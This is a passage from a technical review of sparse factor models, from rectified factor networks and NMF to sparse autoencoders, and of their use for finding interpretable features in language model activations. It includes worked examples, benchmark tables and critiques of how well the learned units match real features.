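subject to two constraints. No entry of μ may be negative, and the squares of each unit's codes must average 1 across the data set.

The second constraint, normalisation, keeps the units in use. Under the Gaussian prior, a factor's most probable value is zero, so every use of a unit carries a likelihood penalty. For a rare or small signal, this penalty can exceed the gain from explaining the signal, and the model does better by treating it as noise. With thousands of units, most could end up unused. Normalisation prevents this, and it makes rare units take large values when they are active. A unit that is equally active on 1% of the data and absent from the rest must have a code of 10 wherever it is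 active, because 0.01 × 10² = 1.

### The projection

Suppose a unit has posterior means of −1, 0.5, 2 and −0.2 on four samples. The RFN first sets the negative values to zero, which gives (0, 0.5, 2, 0). The mean square of these values is (0.25 + 4) / 4 = 1.06, so the RFN divides them by its square root, 1.03, to get (0, 0.49, 1.94, 0). Clevert and colleagues prove that these are the closest values to the original means, in Euclidean distance, that are non-negative and have a mean square of 1.

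If none of a unit's posterior means is positive, the closest solution sets the unit to zero on every sample except the one with the largest mean. For example, (−1, −0.5, −2, −0.2) becomes (0, 0, 0, 2), so normalisation makes the unit strongly active on one sample even though it had no positive evidence on any. The theorem in the paper takes the maximum over units, but only a maximum over samples satisfies the normalisation constraint.

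The projection treats each unit separately, but the quantity to be minimised includes Σ⁻¹, which links units whose patterns overlap. In the earlier NMF example with two overlapping units, the least-squares code was (1.67, −0.33) and the best non-negative code was (1.5, 0). Projecting the least-squares code gives (1.67, 0) instead, because it sets the second entry to zero without recomputing the first.

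### One round of learning

The algorithm alternates between improving the codes (the E-step) and the model's parameters (the M-step), as the standard expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm for factor analysis does.

The E-step computes m for every data point and projects it. Solving the projection exactly is infeasible for large data sets, because normalisation means the data points can't be handled separately. On the researchers' computers, exact solvers ran out of memory when the number of data points times the number of units exceeded about 20,000. For 50,000 images of handwritten digits and 1,024 units, the product is 51 million. But the RFN only needs to bring the codes closer to the optimum in each round. If the simple projection doesn't do this, the algorithm tries shorter steps and then more elaborate methods.

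The M-step moves W part or all of the way towards

W = XHᵀ(HHᵀ + nΣ)⁻¹

where the columns of H are the codes and n is the number of data points. This is the dictionary update of semi-NMF with one extra term, nΣ. The more uncertain the codes are, the larger this term is and the smaller the dictionary entries become. The noise variance of each coordinate then moves towards its average squared error, plus an allowance for the same uncertainty.

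An RFN is thus close to a semi-NMF that also estimates noise, and its dictionary can have entries of either sign. Gillis and Kumar's construction, which makes any code non-negative with one extra unit, therefore satisfies RFN's constraints too, after rescaling. RFN codes are still much sparser than semi-NMF codes because of how the algorithm computes them. Training first subtracts the mean from the data, so each unit's posterior means average to zero. Any unit that varies must therefore have some negative posterior means, which the projection sets to exactly zero. Users who want more zeros can give the factors a prior with a negative mean, or apply dropout, which sets randomly chosen code entries to zero during training.

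### What the theorems promise

Clevert and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a maximum of F. According to their supplement, this may be only a local maximum, and it need not be even a local maximum of the likelihood, because the constraints exclude the true posterior. The proof holds for whichever fallback method the E-step uses. It does not cover dropout or training on small batches, although Clevert and colleagues expect it could be extended to both.

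A second theorem concerns "correctness". When the algorithm converges, W gives the smallest total noise variance possible for the current codes. If the noise is small compared with WWᵀ, the reconstruction error is even smaller, on the order of the noise variance squared, and the model reproduces the data covariance to the same accuracy. The small-noise condition requires at least as many units as coordinates, since with fewer units WWᵀ is zero in some directions.

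"Correct" here means that the model fits the data and their covariance. Neither theorem implies that a unit matches a feature or that a second run would find the same units.

### The benchmark with planted patterns

To compare RFNs with other methods, Clevert and colleagues generated 900 tables of 100 samples by 100 variables. Each table contained 20 planted biclusters, in varying proportions of large ones (20 to 30 samples and as many variables) and small ones (3 to 8 of each). They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, 5 or 10 and fitted every method with 50, 100 and 150 units. The results for 150 units, averaged over all the tables, include these:

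| Method | Zeros in the code | Reconstruction error | Covariance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFN | 85% | 17 | 7 |
| RFN without normalisation | 80% | 142 | 35 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 71% | 130 | – |
| Factor analysis, Laplace prior | 4% | 46 | 976 |
| Factor analysis | 1% | 16 | 263 |
| PCA | 2% | 0 | – |

A denoising autoencoder is a neural network that learns to remove noise added to its input. The zeros for RFNs are exact, while for the other methods any entry smaller than 0.01 in size counts as zero.

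RFN reconstructed the data almost as well as plain factor analysis, with 85% of its code entries at zero. Normalisation accounts for much of this result, since without it the error was eight times as large and the code had slightly fewer zeros. Factor analysis with the even sparser Jeffreys' prior reached 80% zeros, but its errors were extremely large.

RFN's advantage was smaller with fewer units. With 50 units, its reconstruction error was 249, against 251 for the denoising autoencoder, and its covariance error was 108, higher than plain factor analysis's 90. The large gap in covariance error at 150 units is probably due to the fitting procedure rather than the model. Factor analysis's error rose from 83 with 100 units to 263 with 150, even though the larger model can represent any covariance the smaller one can by setting the extra columns to zero.

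A more serious limitation is that none of these measures shows whether the units match the planted biclusters. In a third of the tables, the noise had a standard deviation of 10, while the planted patterns had an average strength of about 1. A method that found only the 20 patterns would leave most of the variation in those tables unexplained. RFN's low reconstruction error therefore means its units encoded a lot of noise.

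Clevert and colleagues acknowledge that normalisation makes the model use all its units, but that some of them will encode random or spurious signals. With 20 patterns and 150 units, most units have no pattern of their own to find, yet each must still reach a mean square of 1. The researchers say that a later step has to separate the real signals from the spurious ones, using labels, additional data or expert judgement.

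### Pretraining and drug discovery

Clevert and colleagues also tested RFNs as a way to pretrain neural networks. In the early 2010s, researchers often trained a network's layers one at a time on unlabelled data before training the whole network on labelled examples, a practice that has since fallen out of use. RFN pretraining gave the lowest error on six of nine image data sets, and on four of those six the difference from every other method was statistically significant. The largest gain was in telling tall rectangles from wide ones, where the error was 0.63%, against 1.99% for the next best method. (The column headed "SAE" in their results refers to stacked autoencoders, not sparse ones.) These results suggest that RFN codes keep information useful for classification, though such codes may still be hard to interpret.

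The drug-discovery results are more relevant to interpretation. Clevert and colleagues trained RFNs with 500 units on data from two projects at a pharmaceutical company, which had measured gene expression in cells treated with candidate drugs. In a project on antipsychotics, one unit was active for only a few compounds, and these compounds strongly reduced the activity of a small group of tubulin genes. Tubulin is the protein that forms the spindle, the structure that separates chromosomes when a cell divides. The pattern suggested that the compounds damaged the cells' genetic material by producing micronuclei, small extra nuclei that form when the spindle fails. Microscopy confirmed the micronuclei.

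In the second project, on cancer drugs, a unit picked out compounds that affected genes with negative feedback on the MAPK pathway, a chain of signals involved in cell growth. It also revealed a few drugs that were unexpectedly inactive. Clevert and colleagues report that other unsupervised methods had missed both findings and that they informed decisions in the projects.

The tubulin result is good evidence that a unit matched a real feature, because the interpretation led to a prediction that a different kind of measurement could test. It also shows a use for a signed dictionary, since the pattern consisted of genes becoming less active than average. But the paper presents this one unit out of 500 as an example, so we can't infer from it what share of the units would pass such a test.

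### RFNs for biclustering

In 2017, Clevert and colleagues adapted RFNs to replace FABIA. Each unit is a bicluster containing the samples with a nonzero code, so choosing the samples requires no threshold. They also made the dictionary sparse by putting a Laplace prior on its entries, which moves each entry towards zero by a fixed amount in every round. They used dropout to discourage units from encoding the same event.

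This time they measured whether the method recovered the planted biclusters. They scored each pair of true and learned biclusters by the Jaccard index, the size of their overlap divided by the size of their union. They then matched the two sets one to one to maximise the total score, and divided that total by the number of biclusters in the larger set. A perfect result is 1, and surplus units lower the result. On 400 simulated data sets, RFN scored significantly higher than 13 other methods, including FABIA and Hoyer's NMF with sparseness constraints. It also did best on three gene expression data sets with known clusters.

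This is stronger evidence than the 2015 benchmark, but it applies to a different situation. The simulated tables contained ten biclusters and the RFN had 13 units, so few units were left over to encode noise. We can't tell from this test how well an RFN with hundreds of units would recover the true patterns.

An application to human DNA shows how one can weed out spurious units. Clevert and colleagues applied RFNs to data from the 1000 Genomes Project, looking for segments that several people had inherited from a common ancestor. Each unit gave a group of people who shared certain rare genetic variants. RFN ignores where the variants lie on the chromosome, so their positions provide a separate check. Variants on an inherited segment should lie close together, whereas chance matches should be scattered. If a segment contains n variants, and each matches by chance with probability p, the probability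 of k or more matches is

Pr(K ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i variants from n. With 100 variants and p = 1%, five or more chance matches have a probability of about 0.3%. Some of the segments that they identified in this way indicated that our ancestors interbred with other hominins before leaving Africa.

Another group used RFN biclusters to look for genes related to cancer survival (*Detecting Cancer Survival Related Gene Markers Based on Rectified Factor Network*, 2020). Other biclustering research has continued to use sparse priors. For example, *Outcome-guided spike-and-slab Lasso Biclustering* (2025) builds on a factor model whose priors encourage sparsity in the weights of both genes and patients.

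### Probability models and sparse autoencoders since 2025

Sparse autoencoders, which learn an encoder to compute their sparse codes, normally have no probability model. The best-known way to add one comes from the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each unit, and its decoder reconstructs the data from a random draw with that mean and variance. VAEs and RFNs maximise the same kind of objective, because F can also be written as

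F = average over the data of [expected log p(x | h) − KL(Q ‖ p(h))]

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps Q close to the prior.

*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains why an ordinary VAE does not produce the sparsity a readable code needs, in which different data points use different units. When a unit does not help reconstruct a data point, the second term of the objective pushes that unit's distribution towards the prior, so the decoder receives pure noise with variance 1. The decoder can block this noise by giving the unit a weight of zero, but this switches the unit off for every data point. The VAE therefore tends to use the same few units for all the data.

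VAEase, a VAE variant by Lu, Zhu and colleagues, multiplies each draw by (1 − σ), where σ is the standard deviation that the encoder outputs for that unit and data point. The decoder receives almost zero from an unneeded unit, whose σ is close to 1, and nearly the full value from a unit in use, whose σ is close to 0. They report sparser codes than those of SAEs and VAEs of equal capacity, without worse reconstruction, on data that included language model activations. An RFN could not turn units off this way because its Σ depends only on W and Ψ and is the same for every data point, so it relies on rectification instead.

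Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a more direct combination of sparse codes and a probability model fails. They added the VAE's Gaussian distribution and KL term to a top-k SAE, which keeps only the k largest entries of each code. Existing implementations fix the variance at 1 and never draw a sample. The KL term then reduces to half the sum of the squared means, so the "variational" SAE is an ordinary SAE with a penalty on large activations. In experiments with 13 training runs per setting, the two seemed to behave differently until Baker and Li matched five implementation details, such as the initial scale of the decoder.

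The penalty made the SAE use its units more evenly. Without it, 75% of the units were active less than a tenth as often as they would be if all units were used equally, but almost none were with it. Normalisation has a similar effect in an RFN. However, normalisation had also greatly reduced the RFN's error, whereas the penalty lowered the SAE's share of variance explained from 0.900 to 0.846.

When Baker and Li let the model learn its variances and draw samples, the share of variance explained fell to 0.329. Removing the KL term raised it only to 0.351, so sampling caused nearly all of the drop. The noise was 80 to 540 times as large as the gap between the values just above and just below the top-k cutoff. Two passes over the same token therefore selected almost unrelated sets of units, with a Jaccard index of 0.109, compared with 0.067 by chance. The experiment used a one-layer language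 model and kept 256 of 2,048 units active, which probably crowds the values near the cutoff, so the problem may be milder in sparser codes. RFNs avoid it altogether because their code is the mean of Q rather than a random draw, and the M-step accounts for the uncertainty with a formula.

Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, starts from a mixture model, in which each data point comes from one of several components, and arrives at a network with no decoder. A linear layer followed by a ReLU computes a distance d_j from the input to each component j, with 0 as the best match. The main term of the loss is

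L = −log Σ exp(−d_j)

which is low when at least one component is close. Its derivative with respect to d_j is exp(−d_j) / Σ exp(−d_i), the probability that component j produced the input. The E-step of EM computes this same quantity, so ordinary gradient descent carries out a form of EM.

The loss has a trivial solution in which every distance is zero for every input. When Oursland trained 64 units on handwritten digits with this term alone, all 64 stopped varying. A penalty on low variance, needed for much the same reason that RFNs need normalisation, kept all 64 varying but left them nearly identical. Adding a penalty on correlations between units cut the measure of redundancy from 1,875 to 29. The correlation penalty has no direct counterpart in the original RFN objective, where only the optional dropout discourages duplicates.

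A linear classifier using the 64 outputs identified 93.4% of the digits, compared with 90.3% for a standard SAE of the same size and about 92% for the raw pixels. The learned weights looked like whole digits rather than strokes, as one would expect from a mixture model. Only 17 of the 64 outputs are nonzero for an average image, so Oursland describes the code as sparse. But a zero in this model means a close match, so an average image matches the other 47 units equally well. The entropy of the component probabilities supports this, since it is 3.85, the value for an even split among 47 components. Unlike the nonzero entries of an RFN code, then, the nonzero outputs are not a list of what an image contains.

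## The case for sparse autoencoders: many more units and a trained encoder

Lee and Seung described an encyclopedia with 200 units, and Clevert and colleagues described the effects of candidate drugs with 500. A language model must handle every subject in the encyclopedia, as well as grammar, programming and dozens of languages. If it represents hundreds of thousands of features, a dictionary of 500 units must merge most of them or leave them out. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have dictionaries of thousands to millions of units, and they compute their codes with a trained encoder, which keeps the amount of computation manageable at that size.

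### Sparse coding

Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced sparse coding in 1996 as a model of the visual system. In the form given by O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, it minimises

Σ ( ‖x − Wh‖² + λ Σ|h| )

where the outer sum runs over data points and every column of W has length 1. The second term is the L1 penalty, the total size of the weights in the code. The algorithm alternates between finding the best code for each data point with W fixed and improving W with the codes fixed. Hoyer's non-negative sparse coding is the same method with negative numbers forbidden. Olshausen and Field allowed both signs, and from patches of natural photographs their method learned small oriented edges.

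The case of a single unit and a single number x shows why the L1 penalty produces exact zeros. The weight h that minimises (x − h)² + λ|h| is x − λ/2 when x is above λ/2, and exactly zero when x lies between −λ/2 and λ/2. The penalty therefore removes units with only weak evidence from the code. But it also makes every positive weight λ/2 too small, an error known as shrinkage.

### Why the dictionary should be overcomplete

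Sparse coding works with any number of columns, including more than the d coordinates of the data. PCA and ICA can learn at most d columns. With more than d, many dictionaries fit the data perfectly, and the NMF and semi-NMF objectives don't distinguish between them. If the superposition hypothesis is right, none of these four methods is enough for a language model.

The theory of compressed sensing suggests how many features a layer could hold. Suppose at most K of N possible features are present at once. Under suitable conditions on the feature directions, solving for the sparsest code recovers every feature's value if the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times K log(N/K). For 20 features present out of a million, K log(N/K) is about 216, so ignoring the constant, a few hundred dimensions could carry a million features. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear readout needs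 the layer's width to grow almost as the square of K, so it can fail on a layer where a sparse solver recovers every feature.

Rare features are another reason to use a large dictionary, with or without superposition. A pattern that appears with strength a on a fraction p of the data accounts for roughly pa² of the squared error. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a unit for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of their tokens. At that frequency, a pattern must be 28 times as strong as one present on every token to contribute as much to the error. A model with few columns will therefore use them for common patterns. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found a systematic relationship between how often a concept occurs and how large a dictionary must be to contain a unit for it.

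Neither argument shows that a particular network has a million features. They show that if it does, a compact factor model cannot list them.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Sparse coding has to solve an optimisation problem for every data point, and Bricken and colleagues had 8 billion of them. An SAE computes the code in a single step:

h = ReLU(Ax + b)

x̂ = Wh + c

The first line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix A belongs to one unit and measures how strongly the input points in a certain direction. The entry of b for that unit, if negative, acts as a threshold that the measurement must exceed. The second line is the decoder, which is a factor model with dictionary W and an offset c that plays the part of the data's average. Training minimises

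‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ h

averaged over the data. The codes are never negative, so the L1 penalty is just their sum. Gradient descent adjusts A, b, W and c together, a few thousand data points at a time.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) set A equal to Wᵀ, so each unit is detected using the same direction it contributes to the reconstruction. This halves the memory and leaves one direction per unit to interpret. Bricken and colleagues trained A and W separately, as most later SAEs do.

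Later variants mostly change how the encoder decides which units are active:

- TopK, the type that Baker and Li modified, fixes the number of active units, for example at 64. It needs no L1 penalty, so it avoids shrinkage. In very wide dictionaries up to 90% of the units can end up "dead", meaning they are never active. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million units, partly by training the dead units to predict what the others had failed to reconstruct.
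- JumpReLU gives each unit its own threshold and leaves values above it unchanged. Its penalty counts the active units. Small changes to a threshold usually leave the count unchanged, so the exact gradient is zero and training uses an approximate one.
- Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested dolls, require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the data without the rest, then a larger part, and so on. This discourages a specialised unit from taking over some of the cases that belong to a general one. In a test with units for the first letter of a word, it cut the rate of such takeovers from 0.49 to 0.05, while the variance explained fell by two percentage points.

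### How the SAE differs from the other factor models

In the table, d is the number of coordinates, n the number of data points and k the number of units. The operation counts come from the update rules and leave out constant factors.

| Method | Signs allowed | Source of sparsity | Maximum number of units | Code for new data | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | No negatives in dictionary or codes | No explicit rule; zeros follow from the signs | No formal limit, but a trivial perfect fit at d | Solve a convex problem | dnk |
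| Semi-NMF | No negatives in codes | No explicit rule, unless the user adds one | No formal limit, but a perfect fit to any data by d + 1 | Solve a convex problem | dnk + nk² + k³ |
| RFN | No negatives in codes | Codes, through rectification | No formal limit | One matrix product, then rectify and rescale | dnk + nk² + k³ |
| ICA | Both signs in both | Codes, indirectly, when the non-Gaussian factors are heavy-tailed | d | One matrix product | dnk, with k at most d |
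| SAE | No negatives in codes | Codes, through a penalty or cutoff | No formal limit; 34 million in 2024 | One matrix product, then ReLU or a cutoff | dnk |

A ReLU SAE is very close to semi-NMF. If we add the penalty λΣH to semi-NMF's squared error and fix the length of the dictionary's columns, we get the SAE's loss, apart from the offset c. In semi-NMF, H can be any non-negative matrix, whereas an SAE's codes must have the form ReLU(AX + b). For the same dictionary, offset and penalty, solving for the codes therefore gives a loss at least as low as the SAE's.

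The penalty also removes much of the freedom that a signed dictionary gives semi-NMF. Gillis and Kumar's construction represented a pure sport article, (3, 0), as 4.24 of "sport plus politics" and 2.12 of "minus politics". With columns of length 1, the second weight becomes 3, and the total penalty is 7.24λ. A dictionary with a plain sport column fits the article equally well with a single weight of 3, for a penalty of 3λ.

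RFNs also compute their codes with one matrix product followed by a rectification, so a fast encoder is not unique to SAEs. An RFN derives its matrix from W and the noise variances, while an SAE learns it, which matters for very large dictionaries. The dictionary updates of semi-NMF and RFN use HHᵀ, which has one entry for every pair of units, or about 10¹⁵ entries for 34 million units. Gradient descent on small batches does not compute HHᵀ. One could also train a sparse semi-NMF this way, so the advantage comes more from the training method than from the model.

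### Three directions in a plane

The cost of computing codes in one step shows up in a small example. Take three columns of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The encoder is ReLU(Wᵀx), with no threshold. If the input is w₁ alone, Wᵀx is (1, −0.5, −0.5). The ReLU sets the negative entries to zero, which gives the correct code, (1, 0, 0).

If the input is w₁ + w₂ = (0.5, 0.87), Wᵀx is (0.5, 0.5, −1) and the code is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The encoder activates the right two units, but at half their true strength, because w₁ and w₂ point partly away from each other and each reduces the other's dot product with the input. The reconstruction is therefore also half of what it should be. Solving for the non-negative code with the smallest sum that reproduces the input gives the correct code, (1, 1, 0). The non-negativity constraint is essential here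 because the three columns sum to zero, which makes w₁ + w₂ the same vector as −w₃. A sparse method that allowed negative codes would return (0, 0, −1).

Doubling the encoder's weights corrects the pair but turns the code for w₁ alone into (2, 0, 0). No choice of weights and thresholds gives the correct code in every case. Let a and b be the first unit's encoder row and threshold. Encoding w₁ correctly at every strength requires a·w₁ = 1 and b = 0. Encoding the pairs w₁ + w₂ and w₁ + w₃ correctly then requires a·w₂ = 0 and a·w₃ = 0. Adding the three equations for a gives a·(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) = 1, but the three columns sum to zero, so the left side is 0.

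O'Neill and colleagues prove more generally that if there are more features than dimensions, and two or more can be present at once, an encoder made of one linear layer and a simple nonlinearity cannot recover every sparse code, even when a solver could. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap. ("Amortised" means that the SAE trains an encoder once instead of running a search on each input.) *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that the encoder must be both expressive enough and trained well enough to close the gap, so imperfect training can widen it.

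The theorem covers every possible sparse code and does not give the size of the error on typical data. Directions 120 degrees apart in a plane interfere heavily. If w₁ and w₂ were nearly perpendicular, with a dot product of 0.1, the encoder would output (1.1, 1.1) for the pair. The gap should therefore matter most for features that have similar or opposed directions and often occur together.

### Encoders that take several steps

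Matching pursuit is a classical algorithm for computing a code one unit at a time. It picks the unit that best matches the input, subtracts that unit's contribution, and repeats on the remainder. For w₁ + w₂, the first two units tie, so suppose it starts with w₁, with a coefficient of 0.5. The remainder is (0, 0.87), which best matches w₂, with a coefficient of 0.75. The next two steps add 0.375 to the coefficient of w₁ and 0.19 to that of w₂. After four steps the code is (0.875, 0.94, 0), and it converges to (1, 1, 0). Each step requires another matrix product, so four steps take about four times as much computation as an ordinary encoder.

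In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built this procedure into an SAE and tested it on images of handwritten digits. With 1,000 units, however many were allowed to be active, it reconstructed the images better than ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs (BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active units per batch). With 10 active units, its reconstructions kept improving as the dictionary grew, while those of the other SAEs levelled off.

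The encoder also affected which dictionary the SAE learned. One-step encoders work well only if the dictionary's columns are close to perpendicular, and Costa and colleagues found that SAEs with these encoders tend to learn such columns. The matching-pursuit SAE learned columns that overlapped more, although the ones it used for any single image overlapped less. It tended to use whole digits in its first steps and then correct them with pen strokes. An SAE with a one-step encoder may therefore miss features that have similar directions.

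Bricken and colleagues tried several classical dictionary-learning methods and chose the simple encoder partly because it is weak. A more powerful solver might recover features that the language model cannot extract from its activations. The model's MLP layers have much the same form as an SAE encoder, so the next layer could plausibly use any feature that an SAE can detect in one step. Shi and colleagues note that this argument was untested when it was proposed. It is also weaker than it seems, because a network could spread a harder computation over several layers.

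O'Neill and colleagues, however, found that giving the encoder a hidden layer improved the recovery of known codes in artificial data with little extra computation, and gave more interpretable units on activations from the language model GPT-2. It is less clear whether stronger encoders are practical at the largest scale. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) leaves open which sparse-coding algorithms can handle tens of millions of units.

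### Early comparisons with NMF

Researchers combined autoencoders with non-negativity before anyone applied SAEs to language models. Hosseini-Asl, Zurada and Nasraoui (2015), in *Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with a penalty on negative weights in both the encoder and the decoder. Their motive was partly speed, since NMF is slow to encode new images. They compared it with NMF, an earlier non-negative autoencoder by Andre Lemme and colleagues, and a sparse autoencoder with unrestricted weights. The reconstruction errors were:

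| Method | Handwritten digits, 196 units | ORL faces, 300 units |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with penalty on negative weights | 1.88 | 5.49 |
| NMF | 2.81 | 7.57 |
| Lemme and colleagues' autoencoder | 4.38 | 15.74 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 7.50 | 8.64 |

Hoyer's plain NMF had failed to find parts in the ORL face images. On the same images, the penalised autoencoder learned units containing eyes, noses and mouths, while NMF again learned mostly whole faces. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues attribute the difference to the penalty being a soft constraint, which discourages negative weights without forbidding them.

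The experiment shows that NMF beat an ordinary sparse autoencoder of that period on both sets of images, and that a model with a trained encoder can still learn readable parts. Its numbers are not evidence for or against today's SAEs. The digit images have 784 pixels, so a model with 196 units is far from overcomplete. The penalised and sparse autoencoders also pass all their hidden units and outputs through a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so their reconstructions are not weighted sums of patterns. The penalised autoencoder's lead over NMF also depended on the number of units, and at other sizes the two methods had similar errors on the digits.

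### The first results in language models

Cunningham and colleagues applied SAEs to Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models. To measure interpretability, they had GPT-4 describe each unit from examples of text that activated it. A language model then used the description to predict the unit's activity on other text, and the unit's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. They scored 150 units per method at each layer. The SAE dictionaries, which had only twice as many units as dimensions, scored far higher in the early layers than PCA, ICA, random directions or the individual coordinates. By layer 4 the SAE scored about the same as ICA, and in the final layer it had almost no advantage.

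The scores were modest in absolute terms. The first five units in the layer 1 dictionary, which Cunningham and colleagues list without selection, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The ICA baseline was also at a disadvantage because it had less data. They ran ICA on about 4 million residual-stream activations, fewer than the number used for both PCA and the SAEs, because it converged slowly. Researchers revised this baseline in 2026.

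In another experiment, they took sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", replaced some units' activity with its values from a sentence about a different person, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the other sentence. Changing a few SAE units had as much effect as changing many principal components. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the advantage came from the penalty and not just from the extra units or the trained encoder.

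Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, worked with a single-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 units and studied one with 4,096 in detail. One of its units responded mainly to Arabic script, which accounted for 81% of the tokens that activated it and 98% of those that activated it strongly. No neuron came close to matching this, and the one whose activity correlated best with the unit's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, yielded a unit whose activity correlated with that of the original Arabic unit at 0.91. A compact dictionary could easily have missed the Arabic unit. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge, however, that they picked their detailed examples for being easy to analyse.

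### Scaling up

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues tested whether the method would work on a large commercial model by training SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 units were active on a token, and each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance. They found units for specific subjects, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and for abstract ones, such as errors in code. Many units responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to images, even though the SAEs were trained only on text.

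The computation needed for training is proportional to the number of units times the number of training steps. With the best split between the two, the loss fell as a power law as computation increased, so Templeton and colleagues could use small runs to plan large ones. But the share of dead units rose with dictionary size, from 2% in the smallest to 35% and then 65% in the largest, which had about 12 million live units out of 34 million.

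Most SAEs available to outside researchers are smaller. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, also from 2024, contains more than 400 SAEs and covers every layer of two open models. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) released a suite for Alibaba's Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, they trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 units at three places in each layer. They still describe the training as computationally expensive.

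A larger dictionary was not always better in their tests, which replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's performance remained. For attention outputs, results varied more across layers with the larger dictionary than with the smaller one at the same sparsity. The number of units is also a poor estimate of the number of features. The Gemma Scope team warned that many of its units probably overlap, and that a dictionary with 30 million units would not show that a model has 30 million features.

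### Reconstruction with 64 coefficients

If the activations are sparse sums over a large dictionary, an SAE should reconstruct them better than PCA with the same number of coefficients. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this in nine language models by comparing a TopK SAE that allowed 64 active units with two forms of PCA. Fixed PCA uses the same 64 components for every token, while adaptive PCA picks the 64 components with the largest coefficients for each token.

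A few extremely large values in the activations complicate the measurement. In GPT-2 they put about 97% of the variance along the first principal component, so an SAE can explain 99.6% of the total and still reconstruct the rest badly. Delisle and Tan therefore measured the share of variance left unexplained outside that component. Four of the nine models gave these results:

| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
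|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

The SAE had the lowest error in all nine models. In GPT-2, choosing PCA's components separately for each token reduced its error from 0.54 to 0.36, and the SAE's learned dictionary reduced it further, to 0.14. The comparison slightly favored PCA, because both forms of PCA could use all 64 coefficients outside the first component, while the SAE had to reconstruct that component too. On tokens with extreme values in Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAE used about 63 of its 64 active units for directions related to that component, and these units differed between training runs. When Delisle and Tan removed the component before training, the error in that model fell from 0.32 to 0.21.

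This is good evidence against describing activations with a compact set of principal components, but weaker evidence for the SAE's particular units. The GPT-2 SAE selected its 64 units from 3,072, whereas adaptive PCA had only 767 components available. Which units are active is itself informative, and having four times as many candidates adds about two bits per coefficient. PCA also does not look for directions that give sparse codes. ICA often finds such directions, but Delisle and Tan did not include it or semi-NMF, so their figures do not show how much of the gain requires an overcomplete dictionary and how much would come from better axes.

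## How a learned unit is read and checked

Each unit has a column of W and a row of H, and either can be used to interpret it. The column shows which pixels, genes, words or neurons the unit combines. The row shows how active the unit is on each data point, so sorting the data by that row puts the unit's strongest examples first. Either reading can mislead, so researchers have devised stricter checks, but a unit can pass any of them without matching a feature.

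### Reading the dictionary vector

When NMF runs on raw data, a unit's column has the same form as the data, so Lee and Seung could print a face unit as a picture or list the top words of a text unit.

For a language model's activations, the column is a list of weights on coordinates that have no obvious meaning. The usual remedy is to translate it into words with the model's own output layer. To predict the next token, the model multiplies its final residual-stream vector by a matrix U with one row per token in the vocabulary, which gives every token a score. Vocabulary projection does the same to a unit's dictionary vector v:

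scores = U · LayerNorm(v)

The model applies LayerNorm, a rescaling, just before its output layer. The top tokens are those the unit would promote if its contribution went straight to the output. For a semi-NMF unit fitted to MLP neurons, Shafran and colleagues first multiply the unit's column by the MLP's output weights, which turns a group of neurons into a direction in the residual stream.

The projection skips all the later layers, so it tends to work worse for units early in the network. It also works poorly for units that no word describes, such as one that tracks position in a sentence.

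The direction that detects a unit may differ from the direction the unit adds to the reconstruction. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) calls the first the "reading map" and the second the "writing map"; in an SAE, these are the encoder and the decoder. ICA codes can also be negative, so a person labelling an ICA unit may have to look at examples with the most negative codes as well as the most positive.

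### Describing inputs and outputs

An input-based description covers the text that activates a unit, while an output-based description covers what the unit makes the model write. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a unit that is active on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Either description alone would mislead, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

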